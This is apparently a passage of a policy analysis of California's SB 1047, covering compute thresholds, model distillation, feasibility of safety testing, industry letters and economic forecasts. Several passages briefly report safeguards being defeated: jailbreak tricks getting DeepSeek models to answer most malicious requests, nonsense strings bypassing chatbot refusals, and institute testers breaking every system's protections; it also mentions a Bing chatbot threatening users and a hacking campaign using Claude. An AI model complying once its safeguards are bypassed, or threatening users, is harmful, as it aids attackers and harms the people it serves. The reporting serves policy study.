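The coalition's August claim about efficient models has held up best, and evidence for it already existed in 2024. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published that March, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. In July, Hooker gave examples of newer models that had overtaken older, large ones with only a small fraction of the weights. Even Transformer, in an article defending compute thresholds, accepted that smaller models sometimes do better.

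DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided a dramatic example three months after the veto. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published enough detail for anyone to estimate the compute. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the total is

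6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 percent of the computing power in SB 1047's threshold. The company said the final training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

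Llama was below the threshold, so Grok-3 is a better comparison. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 after training it with an estimated 4.6×10^26 operations. Five weeks later, DeepSeek released an update of V3 trained with about 1/140 as many. With neither model using extended reasoning, DeepSeek's scored 59 percent on a mathematics competition to Grok-3's 52, and 68 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions to Grok-3's 75. SB 1047 would have covered Grok-3 but not DeepSeek-V3, and it is hard to believe that only Grok-3 needed testing for dangerous abilities.

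Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, makes the gap in the bill wider. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train several small models that other companies had made. These are DeepSeek's results:

| Model | Weights | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
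| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | Not published | 9% | 50% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | Not published | 64% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 80% | 72% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 73% | 62% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 56% | 49% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 29% | 34% |

The 7-billion-weight model can run on a good laptop. It did about as well as GPT-4o on science and far better on mathematics. DeepSeek also tried using trial and error, without R1's examples, to teach a 32-billion-weight model to reason, but that model scored only 47 percent in mathematics. So most of the small models' skill depended on having a large model to copy.

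In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of another model's reasoning, using 16 chips for 26 minutes. On competition mathematics, their model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, whose "medium" rating for weapons risk had alarmed Bengio four months earlier.

SB 1047 would probably not have covered a model distilled from a covered model. Its definition of a derivative listed various kinds of copy, but a distilled model is a different model trained on the original's answers. In April 2025, LawAI raised the same problem with the working group Newsom had set up. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) named distillation and better algorithms among developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete.

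Exam scores make small models look closer to large ones than they are, though. Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion weights and was trained largely on text written by other models, beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions by 56 to 51 percent. It got only 3 percent right on a test of obscure facts, compared with GPT-4o's 39 percent. A small model can learn to reason but has less room to store facts. This matters for biology, where an attacker would need a lot of obscure practical knowledge, and probably matters less for finding flaws in software. Giving a small model a search engine would close some of the gap.

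In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models from six to twelve months earlier. In October, it estimated that models of any size that anyone can download were about three months behind the leading models on average. Both estimates come from general tests, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

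These delays support arguments on both sides. A rule limited to the largest models would control a new ability for perhaps a year before people could run something similar at home. But the largest models usually gain new abilities first, for reasons Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A better training method lets a small developer reach last year's level, but a large developer can use the same method with more computing power and go further. Tests of the largest models would therefore give some warning of what smaller ones would soon be able to do.

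A smaller model could be "even more dangerous" than a larger one, in Newsom's phrase, if it lacked safeguards. Efficiency alone could at most make it equally dangerous, by letting it catch up with the larger model. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also found that DeepSeek's models were less capable overall. A somewhat weaker model that answers nearly everything could well be more useful to a criminal.

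### Simple systems in the wrong place

Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments", but he gave no examples. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, quotes examples from a press report on the veto, which contrasts smaller models handling electrical grids and medical records with large models doing customer service.

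A simple system can do great harm. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program left out many of them. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 18 to 47 percent.

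From 2015, under its "Robodebt" scheme, which did not use AI, Australia's government averaged welfare recipients' yearly incomes to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. It wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The sum is more than twice SB 1047's $500 million threshold.

In both cases the damage came from a bad assumption and from officials who trusted the output. Testing the model for the ability to build weapons would not have found either problem, and a lower compute threshold would not have helped. A rule for anyone who uses software to make important decisions about people might have. California legislators considered one in 2024, Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, which would have required developers and users of such tools to assess their effects, but it did not pass. The harm from careless use is a good reason to pass a bill like that, but it has almost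 no bearing on whether companies should test the largest models for their ability to help with a biological attack.

### From a gap in the bill to a veto

If Newsom was right that some smaller models will be as dangerous as the large ones, SB 1047 would have left part of the danger unaddressed. That would justify a veto only if the burdens of covering the large models outweighed the benefits, a partial law would leave Californians less safe than no law, or a veto would soon lead to a better law. Newsom's sentence about smaller models doesn't support any of these claims.

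The simplest reply is that covering some dangerous models is better than covering none. A city that inspects large restaurants but not food stalls will miss some food poisoning, but that is no reason to cancel the restaurant inspections. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly defends thresholds as imperfect but among the best options available for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

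Supporters also pointed out that extending the bill to smaller models would have made its other supposed faults worse, because it would have covered smaller developers, whose protection was one of the opponents' main themes. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including low barriers for start-ups. Michael Cohen, quoted in the same newsletter, noted that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough. Both thought the argument about smaller models was insincere. Even if they were right, the argument could still be a good one, so it needs an answer on its merits.

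Newsom did link the gap to the veto by saying that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". This would mean that a partial law does harm by making people complacent about the models it leaves out. The more dangerous smaller models are, the less complacency it would take to cancel the bill's benefit. Suppose large and smaller models each pose 100 units of risk, and the bill would cut the risk from large models by 20. Complacency would have to raise the risk from smaller models by 20 percent to cancel that benefit. If smaller models posed 300 units of risk, an increase of about 7 percent would be enough.

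Complacency on that scale is conceivable. Legislators have limited time, and after a year-long fight over AI safety they might have regarded the matter as settled. Assembly staff had already called the bill a strong framework against a loss of control that could end in human extinction, which was a lot to expect from audits of a handful of models. Most voters would not have noticed the yearly weakening that *SB 1047 Is Weakened* criticized, because it would have happened without a vote. A developer could also have advertised that its model fell outside the state's category of dangerous AI.

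But Newsom gave no evidence that any of this would happen. The closest research is about cars, where economists have long asked whether safety rules make people drive less carefully. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) looked for this effect in American seat-belt laws and found no significant evidence of it. The study is about drivers, not legislators, so it proves little about AI, but it is a reason not to assume that a safety law will backfire. Wiener could also have addressed the worry without a veto by adding a yearly public report, written by the bill's new board, on dangerous models the law didn't cover.

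In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as "much narrower than its predecessor", with its main duties applying only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have, so Newsom may have thought that its gaps mattered less. It currently doesn't cover the toxic-molecule program, Evo 2 or DeepSeek-V3, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

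## Whether developers could test for and prevent the harms

SB 1047 required developers of the models it covered to find out whether a model could cause a critical harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill could work only if developers were able to do this. Opponents said nobody yet knew how. Supporters answered that the leading companies had already promised to do much the same thing.

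### Judging a model before it exists

The best-known version of the opponents' case was the "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to judge a model safe before training it but could test it only afterwards. CalChamber (2024) described this problem to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26, on behalf of itself and seven other trade associations.

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill required developers only to decide whether they could make this judgement. The staff expected that most could not and would take precautions instead. On this reading, a positive safety determination exempted unusually safe models from the precautions, and developers could start training without one.

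The version in print by June made this clearer. It provided that a developer "may" decide before training that a model qualified for what was now called the limited duty exemption, so the decision was optional. To qualify, the developer had to expect the new model to do worse on the relevant benchmarks than an existing model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had the exemption, and to be no more capable overall. Developers can roughly forecast average performance from training compute, so this was possible, but it would rarely be useful because few companies would spend $100 million on a model they expected to be worse than a harmless one. The developer could also claim the exemption after training, by testing the finished model.

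CalChamber repeated the objection in June anyway, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted it and recommended deleting the exemption. They also thought it made little sense to exempt any model from a bill that treated all models of this size as risky. There was a good case for deleting the early route to the exemption, since a forecast of a model's average performance reveals little about whether it will have a particular dangerous skill. But the committee also deleted the workable route, testing a finished model, so CalChamber's members lost the exemption entirely.

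A smaller problem of the same kind remained after the June rewrite. In a July 23 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) pointed out a "potential catch-22" in the rule against using a model before assessing it. Giving the model to outside testers might count as using it, so the rule could block part of the assessment. Anthropic also thought it impractical to describe every test in enough detail to repeat it before a training run that might last several months.

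These objections were less dramatic than CalChamber's, but they identified two real defects, which Wiener fixed in August. The final text allowed use for training and evaluation, and it required developers to record the tests they had run in enough detail for the tests to be repeated.

### What the companies had already promised

Senate staff argued that the bill was feasible by pointing to voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for risks including biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks. Staff concluded that the companies the bill would regulate had committed to "similar safeguards".

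They also cited Sam Altman's written testimony to the US Senate from May 2023. Altman said it was vital for companies to test the most powerful models before release and publish the results, and that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4. Assembly staff made the same argument more cautiously in June 2024, writing that the bill's risk assessments matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

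A second set of promises came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. These promises are much closer to SB 1047 than the White House text, which committed companies to testing but set no rule for what to do if a test went badly.

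These promises are fair evidence that developers could run tests, because Altman was describing tests that OpenAI had already run. They are weaker evidence that developers could meet the bill's other demands. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained, and a company can test a model for six months without finding out whether one does. The Seoul commitments also let each company choose its own limits and change them later, whereas under the bill a judge might have decided years afterwards that a company's precautions had been unreasonable. A company could therefore sensibly make these promises and still worry about the bill.

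A company can also easily break a promise, so it can make one without first checking that it can keep it. For example, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), by former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo, listed among the company's failings a premature deployment of GPT-4 in India, "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the incident took place in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users an early OpenAI model without approval. Microsoft at first denied the account, then told The New York Times that a joint safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

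This episode suggests that the voluntary system is unreliable, not that the review was infeasible, since the board could have met before the tests began. Kokotajlo told reporters that SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. The bill is unlikely to have prevented the violation, because GPT-4 was well below its compute threshold. Its whistleblower protections might have applied, as they did not depend on model size.

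Opponents cited the same White House commitments. The California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in August that many of its members had signed them, and gave this as a reason to prefer a national approach. Opponents also called the bill's similar duty infeasible, which is consistent with offering the commitments as an alternative only if they required less than the duty. Supporters complained that they did. Wiener answered at hearings that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure for profit they would face.

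Wiener also warned that the federal measures might not last, since the Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### Unfinished standards

CalChamber's March letter proposed that California wait for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to finish its work before tying any duties to its standards. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, were still making this case on August 30, when they asked for a veto because measurement science and metrics "remain in their infancy".

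Zoe Lofgren gave the most detailed account of the gap in an August 7 letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats. She called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped" and objected that the bill would make firms follow NIST guidance "which does not yet exist".

That last objection was out of date. The March text required developers to implement all relevant guidance, but in June the Assembly committee changed this to a duty to "consider" it. Anthropic, writing two weeks before Lofgren, described the new wording correctly but still disliked having to consider guidance that agencies had not yet written. Some guidance did exist by August, since the AI Safety Institute had published a draft on July 26 about managing the misuse of powerful models.

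Meta made a broader claim in June, in a five-page letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing it called for.

Meta's research contradicts the second statement, at least in part. In December 2023, Meta published CyberSecEval, a set of tests for the cybersecurity risks of language models. About four weeks after Sherman's letter, it released Llama 3.1 with a report on experiments that tested whether the model helped people carry out cyberattacks or plan chemical and biological attacks. Meta reported that the model gave no significant help. The experiments may have had limits, but they were the kind of safety tests the bill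 called for.

There was no agreed passing score, so a developer could run every published test and still not know which result would satisfy a court. Senate staff had partly conceded this in the spring, when they called the language on guidance "arguably overly vague" and noted how often the bill relied on the word "reasonable". Wiener had deliberately left the definition open because nobody could yet fully specify the right practices.

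The lack of a pass mark is a good argument for flexible duties and light early penalties, but a less convincing one for waiting. Standards bodies usually write down what practitioners already do, and companies have less reason to develop good tests if no law requires them. The AI Safety Institute could not require anyone to follow its advice, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities. Waiting for it to finish its work might have delayed a California law for a long time.

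### Safeguards that people can defeat

The bill required developers to test their models and, if they found a dangerous ability, to put safeguards in place. CalChamber complained in a March letter that a developer would have to certify a model as safe "even if someone removes all the protections". The letter cited no research on this, though plenty existed. For example, the UK's AI Safety Institute reported in May 2024 that people could easily get past the safeguards of every model it had tested.

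Lofgren and Eshoo concluded more broadly that AI safety was still an unsolved technical problem. If so, no developer could guarantee that a capable model would never help an attacker. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill required such a guarantee, and told Newsom in September that it focused too much on "unrealistic guarantees".

The bill never required developers to guarantee that they could prevent the harms. The June text stated that its standard, "reasonable assurance", "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". By September, the bill had a less strict standard, reasonable care. A law can require precautions that don't always work, such as locks on a gun shop.

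A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block users and repair weak safeguards after someone finds a flaw, but if it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people hold. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or share open AI, supported responsible development but told Wiener that the bill needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

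Their concern was reasonable. If every safeguard can be removed once a model's weights are published, the developer of an open model can comply only by showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. That is feasible for a weak model but may be impossible for a strong one, in which case the duty would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. Whether such a ban is justified depends more on what society should allow than on what engineers can do.

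Safeguards have improved since then. In December 2025 the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, reported that its experts could still defeat the safeguards of every system they tested. But for one type of biological misuse, this took them more than seven hours on a newer model, compared with ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. This supports the view that developers could make misuse harder, but not that they could rule it out.

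### Anthropic's experience with its own policy

Anthropic was the only major developer to tell legislators about trying to do something like what SB 1047 required. In 2023 it had adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each generation of models for dangerous abilities and tightens security as those abilities appear. In its July letter, Anthropic said it had applied the policy to two major product launches and found it effective, and "a reasonable burden" for any company able to spend $100 million on training.

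The same letter contains some of the best evidence for the other side. Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, but the first launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". The letter called such policies "wet clay" and warned that writing them into law too early could lock the industry into poor practices.

Anthropic therefore proposed to replace most enforcement before a disaster with liability after one. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but could decide what went into it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. CalChamber wanted to hold the user who meant to do harm responsible instead. Anthropic answered that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but developers can in principle train an AI system to refuse.

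The proposal avoids the problem of the missing pass mark, because nobody has to define a good protocol in advance. Its obvious weakness is that most of the risk would fall on other people. Anthropic wrote that sceptics could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril", but a company facing claims far larger than its assets might not be able to pay for the harm it had caused.

Wiener accepted about half of what Anthropic wanted. The table lists its main requests and what the August text did with them.

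| Anthropic's request in July | August text |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible earlier |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone, some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Let the quality of a protocol count in judging reasonable care | Yes |
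| Have developers publish redacted protocols | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Count fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum, no percentage |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | No, still 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | No |

In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic described the bill's new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It said the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs and that compliance would likely be feasible "for companies like ours".

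Anthropic thought the bill's main benefits were that companies would face consequences for misleading the public about their safety protocols, have a financial reason to make the protocols work, and invest more in the science of reducing risk. Its remaining worries were mostly about how officials would use their powers. It thought that the state's rules for auditors could turn into detailed control of safety practices, and that the Attorney General could still go to court before any harm occurred.

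Anthropic told Newsom that compliance was feasible, meaning that it could carry out the bill's procedures, not that they would always work. A company can take reasonable care, satisfy an auditor and still fail to stop an attack. Anthropic also did not publish the costs, staff hours or test results from its two launches, any of which would have let legislators check its opinion.

In its August letter, Anthropic also wrote that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts showed a trend towards serious misuse "in as little as 1-3 years", meaning between August 2025 and August 2027. It gave no probability and cited no particular result. The forecast was consistent with Amodei's statement to the US Senate in July 2023 that he expected a substantial risk of AI helping with biological weapons within two to three years.

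Later events fit Anthropic's forecast fairly well. The company tightened its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and in November 2025 it reported a hacking campaign that used Claude, which it had detected about 13 months after the letter. The campaign was serious misuse, though far short of a critical harm as SB 1047 defined it. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but few companies would choose to announce that hackers had used their product in order to confirm a prediction.

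### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, but the letters have little in common. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security (OpenAI, 2024). He said that federal agencies had the expertise on chemical and biological weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. Kwon also predicted that engineers would leave California.

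In OpenAI's letter, Kwon relied on Lofgren's letter, the opposition of Pelosi and other members of Congress, Biden's executive order and several federal bills as evidence. He cited no test, study or internal finding, proposed no amendments, and did not claim that OpenAI would be unable to test its models. He also described the White House commitments as part of the executive order, although he had correctly written earlier in the letter that they came before it.

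Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and had acknowledged that developers could implement it, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Both claims are slightly overstated. Kwon's letter objected to giving the Attorney General and a state board authority over weapons risks. It also never says that developers could implement the bill; Wiener inferred that OpenAI agreed because the letter didn't dispute it.

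Saunders and Kokotajlo answered their former employer the next day. Both had resigned after losing trust that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, and they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its opposition. They argued that OpenAI had already committed to most of the bill's requirements, to the White House and at Seoul, but that the bill would make it show the public that it was keeping its word. They added that the federal proposals OpenAI preferred would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a dangerous product.

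Their other evidence was about conduct: the deployment in India, a major security breach, the Bing chatbot that threatened users, and exit agreements that had put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI told The Markup that it had removed those terms and that its policy protected employees' right to raise concerns.

These incidents support the case for outside enforcement, but they complicate the claim that the bill required nothing new. If OpenAI often failed to follow its own procedures, then following them under threat of penalties would have been a real change. Saunders and Kokotajlo also quoted Anthropic as writing in its letter that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden", but they left out the word "likely" and the limit to "companies like ours".

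Google and Microsoft also wrote to legislators. In the passage The Markup quotes, Google warned that California would become one of the world's worst places to develop AI, which is a forecast about business rather than testing. Google, Microsoft and Meta all said little about the whistleblower protections.

### Trusting companies that know more than they reveal

Legislators found these letters hard to weigh because the people who knew most about whether the tests worked were employed by companies that the bill would regulate. Those people had the best evidence, but simply believing them would have let the industry decide how it was regulated.

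A company's claim is weaker evidence the more likely the company would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a legislator initially thinks the bill's duties are equally likely to be feasible or infeasible. A trade association might call them infeasible 95 percent of the time when they are, and 80 percent of the time when they are not. A letter from the association calling them infeasible should then raise the legislator's estimate of the probability that they are infeasible from 50 percent to only about 54 percent.

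It is more surprising when a regulated company calls the same duties feasible. If a company would say this 60 percent of the time when the duties are feasible and 20 percent of the time when they are not, its statement raises the estimated probability that they are feasible from 50 to 75 percent. But Anthropic already had a safety policy and some of its competitors did not, so it might have welcomed a law that imposed the cost on everyone. If that raises the chance of it calling infeasible duties feasible from 20 to 40 percent, the estimate falls to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic's letter deserved more weight than CalChamber's but did not settle the matter.

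OpenAI's silence on whether the required tests worked also slightly supports Wiener's side, although it may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI opposed the bill, had tested its own models for years, and would have gained from showing that the tests did not work. Economists who study disclosure have long argued that when a party could easily reveal helpful evidence and does not, others should suspect that it has none. But OpenAI might have wanted to protect trade secrets, and it could hardly have told legislators that its safety tests were useless while telling customers that they were thorough.

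Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a September statement in which AI company employees said it was feasible for companies to test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. Some signatories were contradicting their employers, but like the companies in their letters, they offered no data.

A committee could have asked Anthropic how many staff had worked on its two launches and which ambiguities they had found, and asked OpenAI which of the bill's tests it was not already running. The companies could have answered in private where trade secrets were involved. Without such answers, the evidence suggested that large developers could carry out the bill's tests and procedures at a tolerable cost, but nobody could show how reliably these would prevent a catastrophe.

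The companies' positions a year later fit that conclusion. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic endorsed the bill, praising its disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic had described SB 1047 less harshly to Newsom in August 2024, calling the required protocols "flexible policies" whose details were up to each company. OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to align state rules with national and global standards, so its main concern was again who should write the rules.

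Opponents had a stronger case against SB 1047's audit requirement than they made. The bill would have required annual outside audits from January 2026, 16 months after the Legislature passed it. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed audits for SB 53, but delayed them until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Wiener removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before it passed.

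## Forecasts of damage to California's AI industry

Opponents also argued that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California, whether or not developers could comply with it. OpenAI predicted in its letter to Wiener that engineers would leave. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that companies would "flee the state", taking their tax revenue with them, and Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* expected "developer flight". The most substantial attempt to support this prediction with economic data was a six-page report that CalChamber promoted in August.

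### The Encina report

The report, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), is dated August 12. Encina, a consulting firm, concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of the bill. Its next finding was that the loss is difficult to quantify, because the industry is so young. A forecaster can be sure of damage without knowing its size, but "substantial portions" is already a claim about size. The report contains no estimate of how many companies would close or leave. These are its main figures:

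| Input | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes list of promising private AI companies | 32 of 50 in California | Where well-regarded companies have their headquarters |
| Investment in AI start-ups, 2023 | $27.4 billion, or 52.6% of the world total | The Bay Area's share of investment |
| US job adverts in AI, 2023 | 59% Bay Area companies; 15.31% California | Shares of hiring, from two different sources |
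| Companies in AI, data, science and software | 5,605 | A broad count of California businesses |
| State capital gains tax, 2023 | $17.6 billion | Tax on profits from assets of every kind |
| Research jobs, 2023 | 111,259 jobs paying $24.0 billion | Research in many fields, including AI |
| State income tax on those jobs | $1.86 billion | Tax from the same broad group |
| Goldman Sachs forecast | Almost $7 trillion over ten years | Possible growth in world output from AI |

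These figures measure the size of the industry, not the bill's effect on it. To forecast a loss, Encina needed to multiply them by the share of the industry that would leave because of SB 1047. Losing 1 percent of the $1.86 billion in income tax would cost the state about $19 million a year and losing half would cost $930 million, and Encina's data are equally consistent with both forecasts.

Encina answered that California "has the most to lose" because it dominates the industry. That is true, but this dominance is also some evidence that companies won't leave easily. They have gathered around San Francisco for years despite high rents, wages and taxes, presumably because the engineers and investors are there. Encina said moving to another state could be attractive, partly because it would cost less than moving overseas, but gave no example of an AI company that had moved because of regulation.

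Several of the numbers are also wrong or misleading. Encina wrote that capital gains tax had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase". The increase is about 132 percent, so Encina probably dropped a digit. The correct figure would have supported its argument better, which suggests the error was careless rather than deliberate. A bigger problem is that people also pay this tax on houses and on shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI. Encina conceded that AI companies produced "just a portion" of it but did not estimate how much. Its source was the governor's 2023–24 budget summary, published in January 2023, so the figure for 2023 was a forecast.

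The 111,259 jobs are those in an official industry category for research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology. Encina chose it because it includes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also includes laboratories that study oceans, forests, food and animal diseases. It probably leaves out many AI researchers at Google and Meta, because the government classifies a workplace by its main business. The category is therefore a poor count of AI jobs, which makes the $1.86 billion figure unreliable too. That figure is about $16,700 per worker, roughly what a single person on the average wage of $215,968 would owe.

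The two figures for job adverts are hard to reconcile, since the Bay Area is part of California and can't have a larger share of the same total. The first source may have counted adverts by the employer's location and the second by the job's location. If so, Bay Area companies were already doing much of their hiring outside California.

Only one page of Encina's report deals with what the bill would do. It raised two concerns for start-ups: it was unclear which expenses counted towards the $100 million cost threshold, and growing computing power would soon bring more models under the bill. Encina took both from the interview with Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, so its conclusion was not fully independent support for the investors' view. Midha's first point had some merit, but the second overlooked the fact that the cost threshold was fixed.

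For larger companies, Encina cited 2023 research in which strings of apparently meaningless text bypassed the safeguards of several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. This was real evidence, and one of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill. Encina inferred that developers "might not be able to affirm" that no unreasonable risk existed. That worry was sensible under the June text, which required developers to give reasonable assurance, but it does not explain why a company would close or move. Wiener was also about to replace that standard with reasonable care.

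CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) appeared on August 21, after Wiener had announced that change. It repeated the 32 percent error and the figure of 59 percent of job adverts, but left out the 15.31 percent figure and Encina's warning that the loss was difficult to quantify. After the veto, CalChamber complained in *Artificial Intelligence* that the bill had been "a moving target", which made its full impact difficult to analyse. The complaint was fair, but it applied equally to the analysis CalChamber had been promoting.

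### Where "32 of the top 50" came from

Encina's best-known number is its count of 32 California companies on Forbes' *The AI 50 2024* (2024), a list of the "most promising" privately held AI companies. The headquarters printed in the list match that count. Forbes chose the companies from about 1,900 entries using an algorithm and panels of judges. The venture capital firm Sequoia helped create the list and had invested in 11 of the companies on it.

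The California companies had received about 91 percent of the $34.7 billion raised by the 50 companies on the list, but Encina also described their share as 91.1 percent "of the global total of AI funding". OpenAI alone accounted for nearly a third of the $34.7 billion. Encina's other funding figure, 52.6 percent for the Bay Area, appears on the same page and is a much better guide to California's position.

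The list is weak evidence of which companies SB 1047 would have affected. It leaves out Google and Meta, two of the most likely developers of covered models, because they are publicly traded. Forbes describes only three of the California companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Adept, as developers of AI models. Others on the list train models too, but many sell products such as customer service software or note-taking tools. Twelve of the 32 had each raised less than $100 million. Apart from Midjourney, which had taken no outside money, these companies could hardly have spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model.

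Newsom's veto message also relied on this kind of count, describing California as home to "32 of the world's 50 leading" AI companies. His office had made a similar claim for at least a year. *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2023) gives the number as 35, as does a May 29, 2024 release (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024). By September 5, a few weeks before the veto, the office had changed it to 32 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024).

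Encina's report came out between those two dates, so Newsom's staff could have taken the number from it, but they could also have updated an old line using the Forbes list, which had been public since April. *ICYMI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) repeats the figure of 32 without naming a source. A September 2025 release comes closest to Forbes's own description, counting 33 of the top 50 "privately held" companies (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

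Dropping the words "privately held" changes the meaning, because a list of the world's 50 leading AI companies would have to include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nobody has shown that California would have 32 places on that list. In an interview recorded in PolitiQuote's *32 of the 50 top market cap AI companies [are] in our…*, Newsom went further and called them the top companies by "market cap", meaning stock market value, but most companies on the Forbes list were not publicly traded.

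### Investors, start-ups and open-source developers

Andreessen Horowitz had offered data for its claim that the bill would soon cover start-ups, although it compared existing models with the wrong threshold. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a letter from start-up founders in June. The letter argued, mainly from the bill's wording, that developers would have to answer for misuse they could not foresee, that a false certification could lead to a perjury charge, and that the shutdown requirement would amount to a ban on open-source AI. Only developers of covered models who lied to the state risked a perjury charge, and Wiener removed that provision in August.

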